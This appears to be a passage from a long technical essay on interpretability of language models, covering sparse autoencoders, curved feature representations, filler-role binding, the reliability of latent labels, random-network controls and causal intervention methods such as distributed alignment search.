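If the time of year is represented as a point on a unit circle, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct it from evenly spaced latents with unit-length decoder directions. The largest sum of activations needed to reconstruct a point exactly is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the L1 penalty after the reconstruction is already perfect. Each latent has a readable meaning, such as "late March", but no single latent represents the time of year.

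Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and got this result, with 4, 8 and 24 latents covering shorter and shorter arcs. ("Manifold" is the usual word for a smooth curve or surface of this kind.) They worried that common curves would use up latents that an SAE needs for rarer features. In their model, an SAE with a fixed number of latents gives nᵢ of them to feature i so as to minimize

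p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, so any extra latent goes to the next most common feature. A curved feature, however, can keep taking up more latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

The simulation assumes that the loss on the curve keeps falling slowly as latents are added. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on circles whose points also varied in distance from the center, the loss stopped falling early. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, which is weak evidence that SAEs on real networks don't waste many latents on curves, but the question is still open.

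### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve with a clear function in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model predicts where the lines will break, although it receives only tokens and not the page layout. It has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum".

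In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten responded to the number of characters so far. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Mixtures of two or three neighboring latents followed this curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

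A researcher who had looked for a single "character count" direction would have found one, since a simple linear readout predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985). But a curve can do things that a line can't. Suppose the model stored the count c and the line width w as angles cδ and wδ on a circle, where δ is the angle for one character. An attention head could rotate the count by five characters and take the dot product:

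cos((w − c − 5)δ)

Within the relevant range, the dot product is highest when exactly 5 characters remain on the line, whatever the line's width. If the model stored the character count c and the line width w along a single direction, their dot product would be proportional to c times w, which does not peak at the end of the line. Haiku's attention heads make a similar comparison in more dimensions. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

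Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count. The model changed its prediction about the line break to match the new count. Removing that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents helped them find the right quantity to probe for, after earlier attempts without the latents had mostly targeted the wrong ones. But describing the mechanism latent by latent involves many small parts and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is much simpler to work with, but the procedure found only the latents. To combine them into a curve, the researchers first needed a hypothesis about the underlying variable, which they realized was a character count.

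### Recovering a shape from groups of latents

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to automate the second step. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve or surface:

- Capture: a small, fixed set of latents spans the space that contains the whole shape.
- Shattering: different latents cover different stretches, with almost no overlap.
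- Dilution: many latents overlap partially, and no small set accounts for the shape.

SAEs were first trained on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. Using fewer shattered the shapes, and using many more diluted them.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. On average, reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, so these SAEs were in the diluted range. Some of the latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work, gives a temperature example in which the latent at one end of the curve is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and one at the other end is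 about extreme heat. Both labels are fair, but someone reading a list of thousands of latents could easily miss that the two belong to one variable.

To find such groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics. It estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how common each latent is and for the influence of the other latents. Links are positive between latents that capture a shape jointly and negative between latents that divide it among themselves. Negative links are just as useful as positive ones for finding the group.

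On a Llama SAE, the method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colors and political bias, and the shape of each representation was visible in the space its latents spanned. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Procedure-first methods can therefore recover some curved representations, provided that analysts don't treat each latent as a unit.

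The rule used to group latents matters a good deal. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but this did not separate the groups in a comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, because latents for neighboring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. That comparison covered only three latents for each of three known shapes, so it is far from conclusive. Bhalla and colleagues also call their own method "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

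Curves may explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds, since two runs can divide the same curve into arcs at different points. Researchers might find more agreement between runs by matching whole groups of latents than by matching single latents.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

Researchers can also infer too much continuity. A curve drawn through the average activations for the seven days of the week will pass through points between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the network uses those points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it does in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B.

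When they moved activations around the ring at constant speed in an early layer, activations in a late layer changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as if jumping from one day to the next. Part of the earlier evidence for a continuous ring came from Engels and colleagues, who found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but they also found shifts of similar size from phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy".

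Another experiment used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the ring, along a direction for early and late, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. When a text was ambiguous between two days, activations moved toward the center of the ring instead of around it.

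Seven separate clusters may be the right answer for days of the week, but a clustering procedure would still have trouble finding them. In web text, activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 of the ring's radius from their average, while neighboring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues cut the scatter to 0.23 by substituting each of the other six days into every text and subtracting the average of the seven versions. They could do this only because they already knew the seven units. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a real state, and that days are already discrete, so a variable like color could behave differently.

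The model may also not use the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what is six months after August?" The model stores August on a circle of months, but around layer 18 it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers took the part of the activation that contains the result and copied it into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting cases where it answered 114 instead of 14. The copied activation produced different numbers depending on whether the model had reached March as 3 or as 15, although both are the same point on a circle of twelve months.

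This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the starting month on the circle would change the number that the model goes on to add. The model also stores the sum on circles, but these have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than months. A researcher who correctly identified the circle of months but assumed that the model rotates around it would have been wrong about the algorithm.

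### Fillers and roles

A network must also represent how things are combined. If the activation for a sentence were just the sum of one direction per word, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would have the same activation. The network needs some way to bind each word to its position.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that networks could do this with tensor products. The words are fillers, positions such as subject and object are roles, and each has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, written f ⊗ r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The sentence is the sum of its bound pairs:

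f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose that "dog" is (1, 2), "cat" is (3, 1), the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, we get:

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| dog as subject | (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) |
| dog as object | (0.8, −0.6, 1.6, −1.2) |
| cat as subject | (1.8, 2.4, 0.6, 0.8) |
| cat as object | (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6) |
| the dog chased the cat | (3, −1, 2, 1) |
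| the cat chased the dog | (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) |

The two sentences now have different vectors, and a simple linear step called unbinding recovers who did the chasing. In the first sentence, the dot products of (3, −1) and (2, 1) with the subject role are 1 and 2, which gives (1, 2), or "dog". No single number in the sentence's vector represents the dog, just as no single part of "took" represents the past tense.

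The geometry is awkward for a procedure that relies on closeness. "Dog as subject" and "dog as object" are at right angles, so their directions don't show that they share a word, while "dog as subject" and "cat as subject" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. An SAE could still return a readable latent for every noun-role pair, but with 10,000 nouns and 20 roles it would list 200,000 latents and leave out the rule that builds every pair from only 10,020 vectors.

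Two papers from August 2026 argue that trained networks use this structure without being designed to. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* fits a sum of filler-role products, followed by one linear step, to a network's activations. The researchers then feed the result to the rest of the network in place of the real activation. Behavior changed little or not at all in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven large language models. When the researchers edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

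Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, report that the formula explained 94% of the variance in small networks that copy or reverse lists. When the formula's approximation replaced a network's own representation, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variance in models built to produce sentence vectors, but for language models the guaranteed minimum was only 60%.

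Several familiar methods also follow from the formula. For example, it implies that changing one word in one position should shift the activation by the same amount whatever the other words are, and this was roughly true. SAEs constructed from the formula performed about as well as trained ones, so an SAE that works well is not evidence against filler-role structure.

However, some of this evidence, including the constant shifts, would look the same if a network had a separate direction for every filler-role pair. A good fit can also be misleading, because with long enough filler and role vectors the final linear step can map each pair to any vector. Testing generalization to unseen pairs distinguishes the two accounts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a formula fitted without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject still worked on such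 sentences. A list of separate pairs would have failed on them because it would have had no entry for "scientist" as a subject.

I find that convincing as evidence of structure, but it isn't a success for discovery procedures.

Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles by hand and used sentences that all followed one pattern, so they began with a hypothesis about the units and tested it. They note that an unsupervised version of the method exists.

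### Features that do not form a dictionary

Some interpretability researchers doubt that a dictionary could list a network's features even if every feature were an ordinary direction. They imagine a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that predict who might have an allergic reaction read the furriness direction. The model also uses the size direction for houses.

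A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6), and the circuits read 1 for bear, 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness. All three readings are correct. But if a dictionary contains all three directions and uses those strengths, it returns

1(0.8, 0.6) + 0.8(1, 0) + 0.6(0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

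This sum is twice the activation. Halving the strengths corrects the sum, but then none of them matches what the circuits read. The dictionary can instead use "bear" alone or the two attributes alone. An SAE with an L1 penalty would use "bear", because its total strength is 1 and that of the two attributes is 1.4.

A dictionary of animals makes the allergy circuit look more complicated than it is, because the circuit then has a connection to every furry animal. A dictionary of attributes does the same to the circuit for elephant facts, which then has connections to about 50 attributes. Better training would not help, because the problem comes from requiring the features to add up to the activation.

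This model can represent an elephant only through its attributes, so one could object that the attributes are the real units and the elephant is only a bundle of them. But the model has circuits that respond to that particular bundle, and an analyst who leaves the bundle out will find those circuits hard to recognize. Because the model is imaginary, the argument does not show how often circuits in real networks read the same space in different ways.

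Proponents of procedure-first methods suggest first splitting the network's weights into simple circuits, then defining features as the directions those circuits read from and write to.

### Readable latents and holism

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about holism, the view that an item has its meaning only through its relations to all the others. Language models seem to support holism, because they learn about words from the contexts in which they appear, much as Harris proposed to do. Readable latents suggest instead that "Albert Einstein" gets its meaning from parts such as fame, science and German, each of which makes sense by itself.

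Some holists reply that their view is compatible with the discovery of such latents, provided that the features are countable. Absorption gives them some support, since what a readable latent covers can depend on which other latents are in the dictionary. But this dependence may be a property of SAEs rather than of the networks they are trained on.

It is harder to judge whether curves meet the condition about counting. Ten latents cover the character counts in Haiku, but they overlap, and larger dictionaries split some of them further. If every point on a continuous curve is a feature, there are too many to list even in principle. Treating the whole curve as one feature makes counting easy, but then the feature is no longer a latent.

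## Whether a readable unit is evidence of a real one

Each of the ten latents for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a meaning a person could state, such as "about 35 to 55 characters into the line". Researchers often take a clear meaning as evidence that a latent corresponds to something real in the network. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same procedure returns readable latents when the network contains nothing for them to correspond to.

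### Writing and scoring labels

Thousands of latents are too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write a label from examples and another use the label to predict the latent's activity, as Cunningham's group did with Pythia. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace this method to a 2023 project that labeled each neuron of GPT-2 XL from the texts on which it was most active. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and real activity. A low correlation can result from a polysemantic neuron, a bad label or a bad prediction. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high correlation is also ambiguous, because it may partly reflect how good the predicting model is at spotting patterns.

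Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that need less. In detection, a judge model reads the label and decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on them. An SAE with random starting weights scored 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the tests do reject an untrained SAE.

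### False alarms and misses

A label produces a false alarm when it fits a text that doesn't activate the latent, and a miss when it doesn't fit a text that does. False alarms lower precision, which is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, and misses lower recall, which is the share of activating texts that the label fits.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64 for labels of SAE latents in a small Llama model. If 50 of 100 test texts activate a latent, a label with those scores correctly identifies 32 of them, misses 18 and wrongly includes about six other texts. The paper attributes the low recall to writing labels from the texts that activate a latent most strongly, so the labels don't cover texts that activate it weakly.

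Suppose the 15 strongest examples for a latent are all legal contracts. The latent might also be weakly active on recipes and instruction manuals, and inactive on half of all contracts. The list would look the same, because it leaves out weak activations and inactive texts. A fairly simple way to include the weak activations is to draw examples from the whole range of the latent's activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that labels scored significantly better with examples chosen this way.

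False alarms are also more common in practice than a balanced test suggests, because most latents are rarely active. If the latent in the example above is active on only one text in 100, then 10,000 texts include 100 that activate it, and the label fits 64 of those. At the same false-alarm rate as before, six in every 50 inactive texts, the label also fits nearly 1,200 of the other 9,900. Only about 5% of the texts that fit the label would activate the latent, even though the label's precision in the balanced test was 0.85.

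### Sensitivity to new examples

A false alarm may occur because the label is too broad or because the latent fails to activate on inputs it should cover. Absorption can cause the second problem, as when the "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents without labels. They gave 15 excerpts that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

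They applied the test to 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million latents. Most did well. But of the 1,347 with a readability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human annotators compared them with the latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

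SAEs with larger dictionaries were less sensitive, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Absorption probably explains part of the decline, but Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, were also less sensitive at larger sizes.

These figures cover only common latents that stay active when the surrounding text is cut to a few words. This restriction excluded 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries, and nobody knows whether the excluded ones would do better or worse. About 6% of the remaining readable latents had a serious fault that reading their examples would not reveal. That share is small, but it matters to someone who wants a latent for harmful requests to be active on every such request.

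### The missing premise

Suppose that a latent passes all these tests, so that its label is accurate and it is active on new examples. The argument that it corresponds to a unit of the network then has this form:

1. The label accurately predicts when the latent is active.
2. If the network had no corresponding unit, the procedure would probably not have returned such a readable latent.
3. Therefore the latent probably corresponds to a unit of the network.

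Labeling scores support the premise about accuracy. The other premise usually goes unstated, and no score for a single SAE can support it. Its importance is clear from Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before × P(readable | real unit) / P(readable | no such unit)

Suppose an analyst gives a latent a 50% chance of matching a real unit, and 90% of latents that match one are readable. If 30% of the other latents are readable too, a readable latent has a 75% chance of matching a real unit. If 85% of the others are readable, the chance is 51%, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from the latent's readability.

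To estimate how often readable latents appear without a real unit, researchers need a control network that they know has learned nothing.

### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights is such a control, because training has not taught it anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each:

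- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number from a distribution with the same mean and variance
- the same, except that each token kept the vector it had learned in training

They also ran a stricter control, in which they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. "Cat" had a different vector each time, so the activations contained no information about the text.

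Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 random latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the strict control, the scores were close to chance. Scores for the randomized versions of the largest model overlapped with those for the trained version. Reconstruction measures were also often similar.

The overlap is not universal. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken's group found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. SAEs also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, is not necessarily rare in the data, while most words and topics in a text are rare.

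They did find that latents from trained and random networks differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent ideas that many different words can express. Fuzzing does not give a higher score for a wider spread. A latent for the token "cat" scores high because it is very easy to label.

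By the same reasoning, a readable latent that covers many different words should be better evidence that the network learned something, since random networks rarely produce one. But covering many words is not enough without a readable label, because latents in the strict control consistently did so and meant nothing.

### Structure that comes from the input

One reply on behalf of SAEs is that random networks are not empty. They receive text, which has plenty of structure, and pass much of it on. Suppose that an input vector combines two features with directions p and q at strengths a and b. If a layer multiplies the vector by a matrix W, the result is

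W(ap + bq) = a(Wp) + b(Wq)

The features now have different directions but the same strengths. If only a few features were active before the multiplication, only a few are active after it, even if every number in W is random, so an SAE may be able to find Wp and Wq. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that the sparse structure can survive those too.

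On this view, the "cat" latent in a random network is correct, because the word "cat" recurs in the text and the network carries that information forward. The latent accurately describes the data, though no learned computation produced it. Harris similarly distinguished the structure of a language from whatever its speakers have in their heads.

I accept this reply for researchers who use such latents to find out what is in a collection of text. It doesn't justify using them to find out what a network has learned, because a trained network also passes on the structure of its input, and readability alone doesn't show which latents the network inherited from that input and which it learned.

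The reply also may not apply to every readable latent. An SAE could sparsely describe the outputs of a small random network even when the inputs were random noise, almost as well as when the inputs had structure. Some sparsity may therefore come from the network's design rather than from the text or the training. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each source contributes in language models. They claim only that average scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained networks than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

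### SAEs with random parts

The opposite control keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents:

| Version | What stays random | Variance explained |
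|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 85% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | each latent's direction stays within about 37 degrees of a random start | 79% |
| Frozen decoder | the directions that the decoder adds up | 57% |
| Frozen encoder | the directions that the encoder uses to detect latents | 48% |

GPT-4o-mini then labeled 200 latents from each SAE and used each latent's label to predict which of 100 texts activated it, when half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some soft-frozen SAEs also performed nearly as well as trained ones in tests of editing a model's answers and classifying texts.

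Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen SAE can hardly have learned the network's features. The chance that any given feature direction lies within reach of even one of its latents is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. However, a latent can lean toward a feature without reaching it. If r is the random start and f is a feature direction at right angles to it, the rules allow

0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a latent is active, which is all that a label describes. A soft-frozen latent could therefore be readable because it detects a real feature, even though it reconstructs that feature in a distorted direction.

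The frozen encoder is a better control for readability, because each latent's activity depends on a random direction and only its threshold can adapt. Roughly 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is far below the trained SAE, so learning clearly helps, but it is still a lot for randomly chosen directions. A likely reason is that the activations furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, and similar activations often come from similar words.

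These results add to the ones from random networks, but the two sets support different conclusions. The frozen SAEs were applied to Gemma, a trained network, so their readable latents may get their meaning from what Gemma had learned. The frozen SAE results show that a readable latent can appear even when the SAE hasn't found the right direction.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues measured what share of known directions SAEs recover. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were directions. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance.

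They then made some directions more common than others, with frequencies ranging from about six inputs in 100 to three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, so this test may be a poor guide to real activations. For example, TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. Still, an analyst who looked only at the variance explained could not have told that most of the directions were missing.

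### A microprocessor with known parts

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty checking their methods, since nobody has a complete account of a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard methods on something that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

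They first removed one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. The remaining 385 transistors each mattered to some games and not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add binary numbers, and a game fails if it needs a broken circuit. An analyst might wrongly conclude from these failures that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

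Jonas and Kording also recorded how often each transistor switched on at different brightness levels of the last pixel on the screen. A few switched on much more often at certain levels, which could serve as a readable label for them. Yet none of the five examples in the paper was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

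Non-negative matrix factorization did better. It describes the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few signals that can't be negative, so it is related to the SAE, but it used six units instead of thousands. When the six were compared with 25 signals that engineers know the chip uses, some closely matched the two phases of its clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The procedure found these real parts of how the chip works without using any prior knowledge of them.

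The analysis did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting three games exercises only some of the chip's functions, and that a chip repeating one operation might have given clearer results. Their study gives strong reason not to label single components by what they correlate with, which most interpretability researchers already accept for neurons. The results are more favorable to methods that decompose the activity of many components together, as SAEs do, although recovering a clock signal falls far short of explaining how a computer works.

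### Grammars with known variables

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs. They trained small language models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. Because they had written the grammars, they knew which variables a model would need to track. More than 99% of the models' output followed the rules.

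In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before the things it applies to, so "4 + (7 − 2)" becomes "+ 4 − 7 2". To know when an expression is complete, a reader can count how many parts are still needed:

| Symbol just read | Parts still needed |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 |
| + | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| − | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 |

One latent's activity had a correlation of 0.97 with whether one more part was needed. This is a real example of something like the loop counter imagined earlier, and Menon and colleagues could recognize it because they inspected the latents with the grammar in mind. In the English fragment, a latent for adjectives had a correlation of 0.985 with its label, and one for adverbs had a correlation of 0.999.

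The results depended heavily on how they set up the SAEs. In the English fragment, when they replaced the model's activations with a TopK SAE's reconstructions, from less than 1% to 92% of the model's output was grammatical, depending on how they normalized the vectors. They therefore looked for readable latents only in SAEs that reconstructed the activations well.

When the counter latent was fixed at its highest value, at zero, or at the negative of its highest value, a model that needed four more parts still produced four. Fixing the adjective latent at 11 different values had essentially no effect on the mix of words. An SAE trained with an extra term that rewarded predictable effects had adjective, verb and adverb latents that changed the output as expected, but the output became much less grammatical once the changes were large enough to notice.

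These latents would probably have passed a comparison with a random network. An untrained model gives the ten adjectives in the vocabulary unrelated vectors, so a latent that covers all ten most likely depends on something the model learned. The model has to keep track of adjectives, since only a noun can follow one. Other latents may have carried the same information, in which case changing one at a time would have had little effect. But the adjective latent's label accurately described a property the model needed, and the model still wrote the same sentences whatever the latent's value.

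## Whether the network uses the units

A latent can have an accurate label but no effect on the output, because an activation can contain information that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose that the two-neuron layer, with Spanish along (1, 1) and questions along (1, −1), feeds into a step that uses only the sum of the two neurons. That sum is 2 for both Spanish inputs and 0 for both English ones. A classifier trained on the activations would detect questions perfectly, and an SAE might return a clean latent for them, but changing that property in the activations would not affect the output. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) points out that a good classifier does not guarantee that the network makes the same distinction in its later steps.

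### Deleting, steering and swapping

To find out whether a network uses a unit, a researcher has to change the unit and watch the output. Ablation deletes the unit, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Deleting a unit the network uses may have no effect if another part of the network carries the same information. Deletion can also make a unit look more specialized than it is, as with the supposed "Donkey Kong transistor".

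Steering pushes an activation along a direction, as Bricken's group did with the Arabic latent. Strong steering can take the activation well outside its normal range. Tripling the adjustment to Whisper ruined its transcripts, but that result is poor evidence about how Whisper handles ordinary speech.

An interchange intervention uses a value that the network computed itself. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and stores part of an activation. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the same part of the activation with the stored value.

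The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. A model that adds the way children learn to would carry a one for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, but not for 30 + 47. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain part of the activation holds the carry, and copies that part from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25". If they are right, the model adds the tens without the carry and answers 32. If it still answers 42, the swapped part had no effect. If it answers 77, the part holds the whole answer and not just the carry.

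The swapped value is realistic, but its combination with the other activations may not be. Adding 7 and 5 in the ones column always produces a carry, so even this intervention, which removes the carry, puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself.

### Stating an algorithm first

Causal abstraction generalizes this test. The researcher writes a small algorithm with named variables, such as the carry, and assigns each variable to a part of the network's activations. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if the same swap in both always leads to the same output. Nobody can try every swap in a large network, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the two agree.

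The variable need not correspond to a neuron. Distributed alignment search looks for the directions that play its role. It starts with random directions and leaves the network's weights alone. For each training pair, it swaps the activation along the current directions, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the directions to bring the two closer. With a single direction a of length 1, a base activation b and a source activation s, the swap gives

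b + (s · a − b · a)a

For example, let a be (0.6, 0.8), the base b be (2, 1) and the source s be (−5, 0). The base has strength 2 along a and the source has strength −3, so the new activation is (2, 1) − 5(0.6, 0.8) = (−1, −3). Its strength along a is −3, like the source's, and the part at right angles to a is unchanged.

This is the strongest form of hypothesis-first research. The researcher predicts a specific output, such as 32, that the network would never give without the intervention. Many wrong hypotheses would fail on the first few pairs. The search finds where the variable is, so the researcher doesn't have to guess. The directions don't have to be readable either, because the variable already has a meaning from its role in the algorithm. A loop counter might look like noise to someone reading examples, but it would be easy to test this way.

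### Tests on English grammar

Arora and colleagues tested seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which the model should continue with "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which it should continue with "are". If a direction encodes the subject's number, replacing the base's value along that direction with the source's should make the model continue the base with "are".

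Each swap's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changed the odds. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap and a quarter as likely afterwards, the odds changed by a factor of 16, and the score is about 2.8. A swap with no effect scores 0.

They also ran a control task to check whether a method could create an effect that the network had no mechanism for. In a task about gender, for instance, they replaced the correct continuations "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give". The results for the model with one billion parameters include:

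| How the method finds the direction | Score | Score after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means with two clusters | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Alignment search had by far the largest effect, but about two thirds of it disappeared after the subtraction, leaving a smaller effect than the linear probe's. The search uses the model's output during training, so it can find a direction that makes the model output "dog" even though the model never learned to do so from its training text. It also found effects in an untrained model. A large effect is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless the researcher also reports a control.

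K-means and principal components used no labels and still did much better than a random direction. This is less of a success for procedure-first methods than it seems, because the choice of sentences had already singled out the property of interest. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in that property.

Arora and colleagues also traced single properties, such as negation, through the network. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence with "The" in place of "No" takes "some". In the final model, information about negation moved to the word "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Early in training, it had gone straight from the first word to the position where the model predicts "any". Nobody had to propose these routes in advance, so starting with a hypothesis about one variable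 can still lead to discoveries about the mechanism around it.

### Latents, neurons and learned directions

Mueller and colleagues added SAE latents to the comparison. Their tasks include multiple-choice questions, for which they proposed an algorithm that finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter there. To separate these two variables, they used source questions whose letters and correct position differ from those of the base question. Swapping in the source question's position should make the model give the base question's letter at that position, while swapping in the source question's answer letter should make the model give that letter.

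Mueller and colleagues used the proposed algorithm to learn the directions in alignment search. For neurons, principal components and latents, they instead used it to train a mask to select which ones to swap. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

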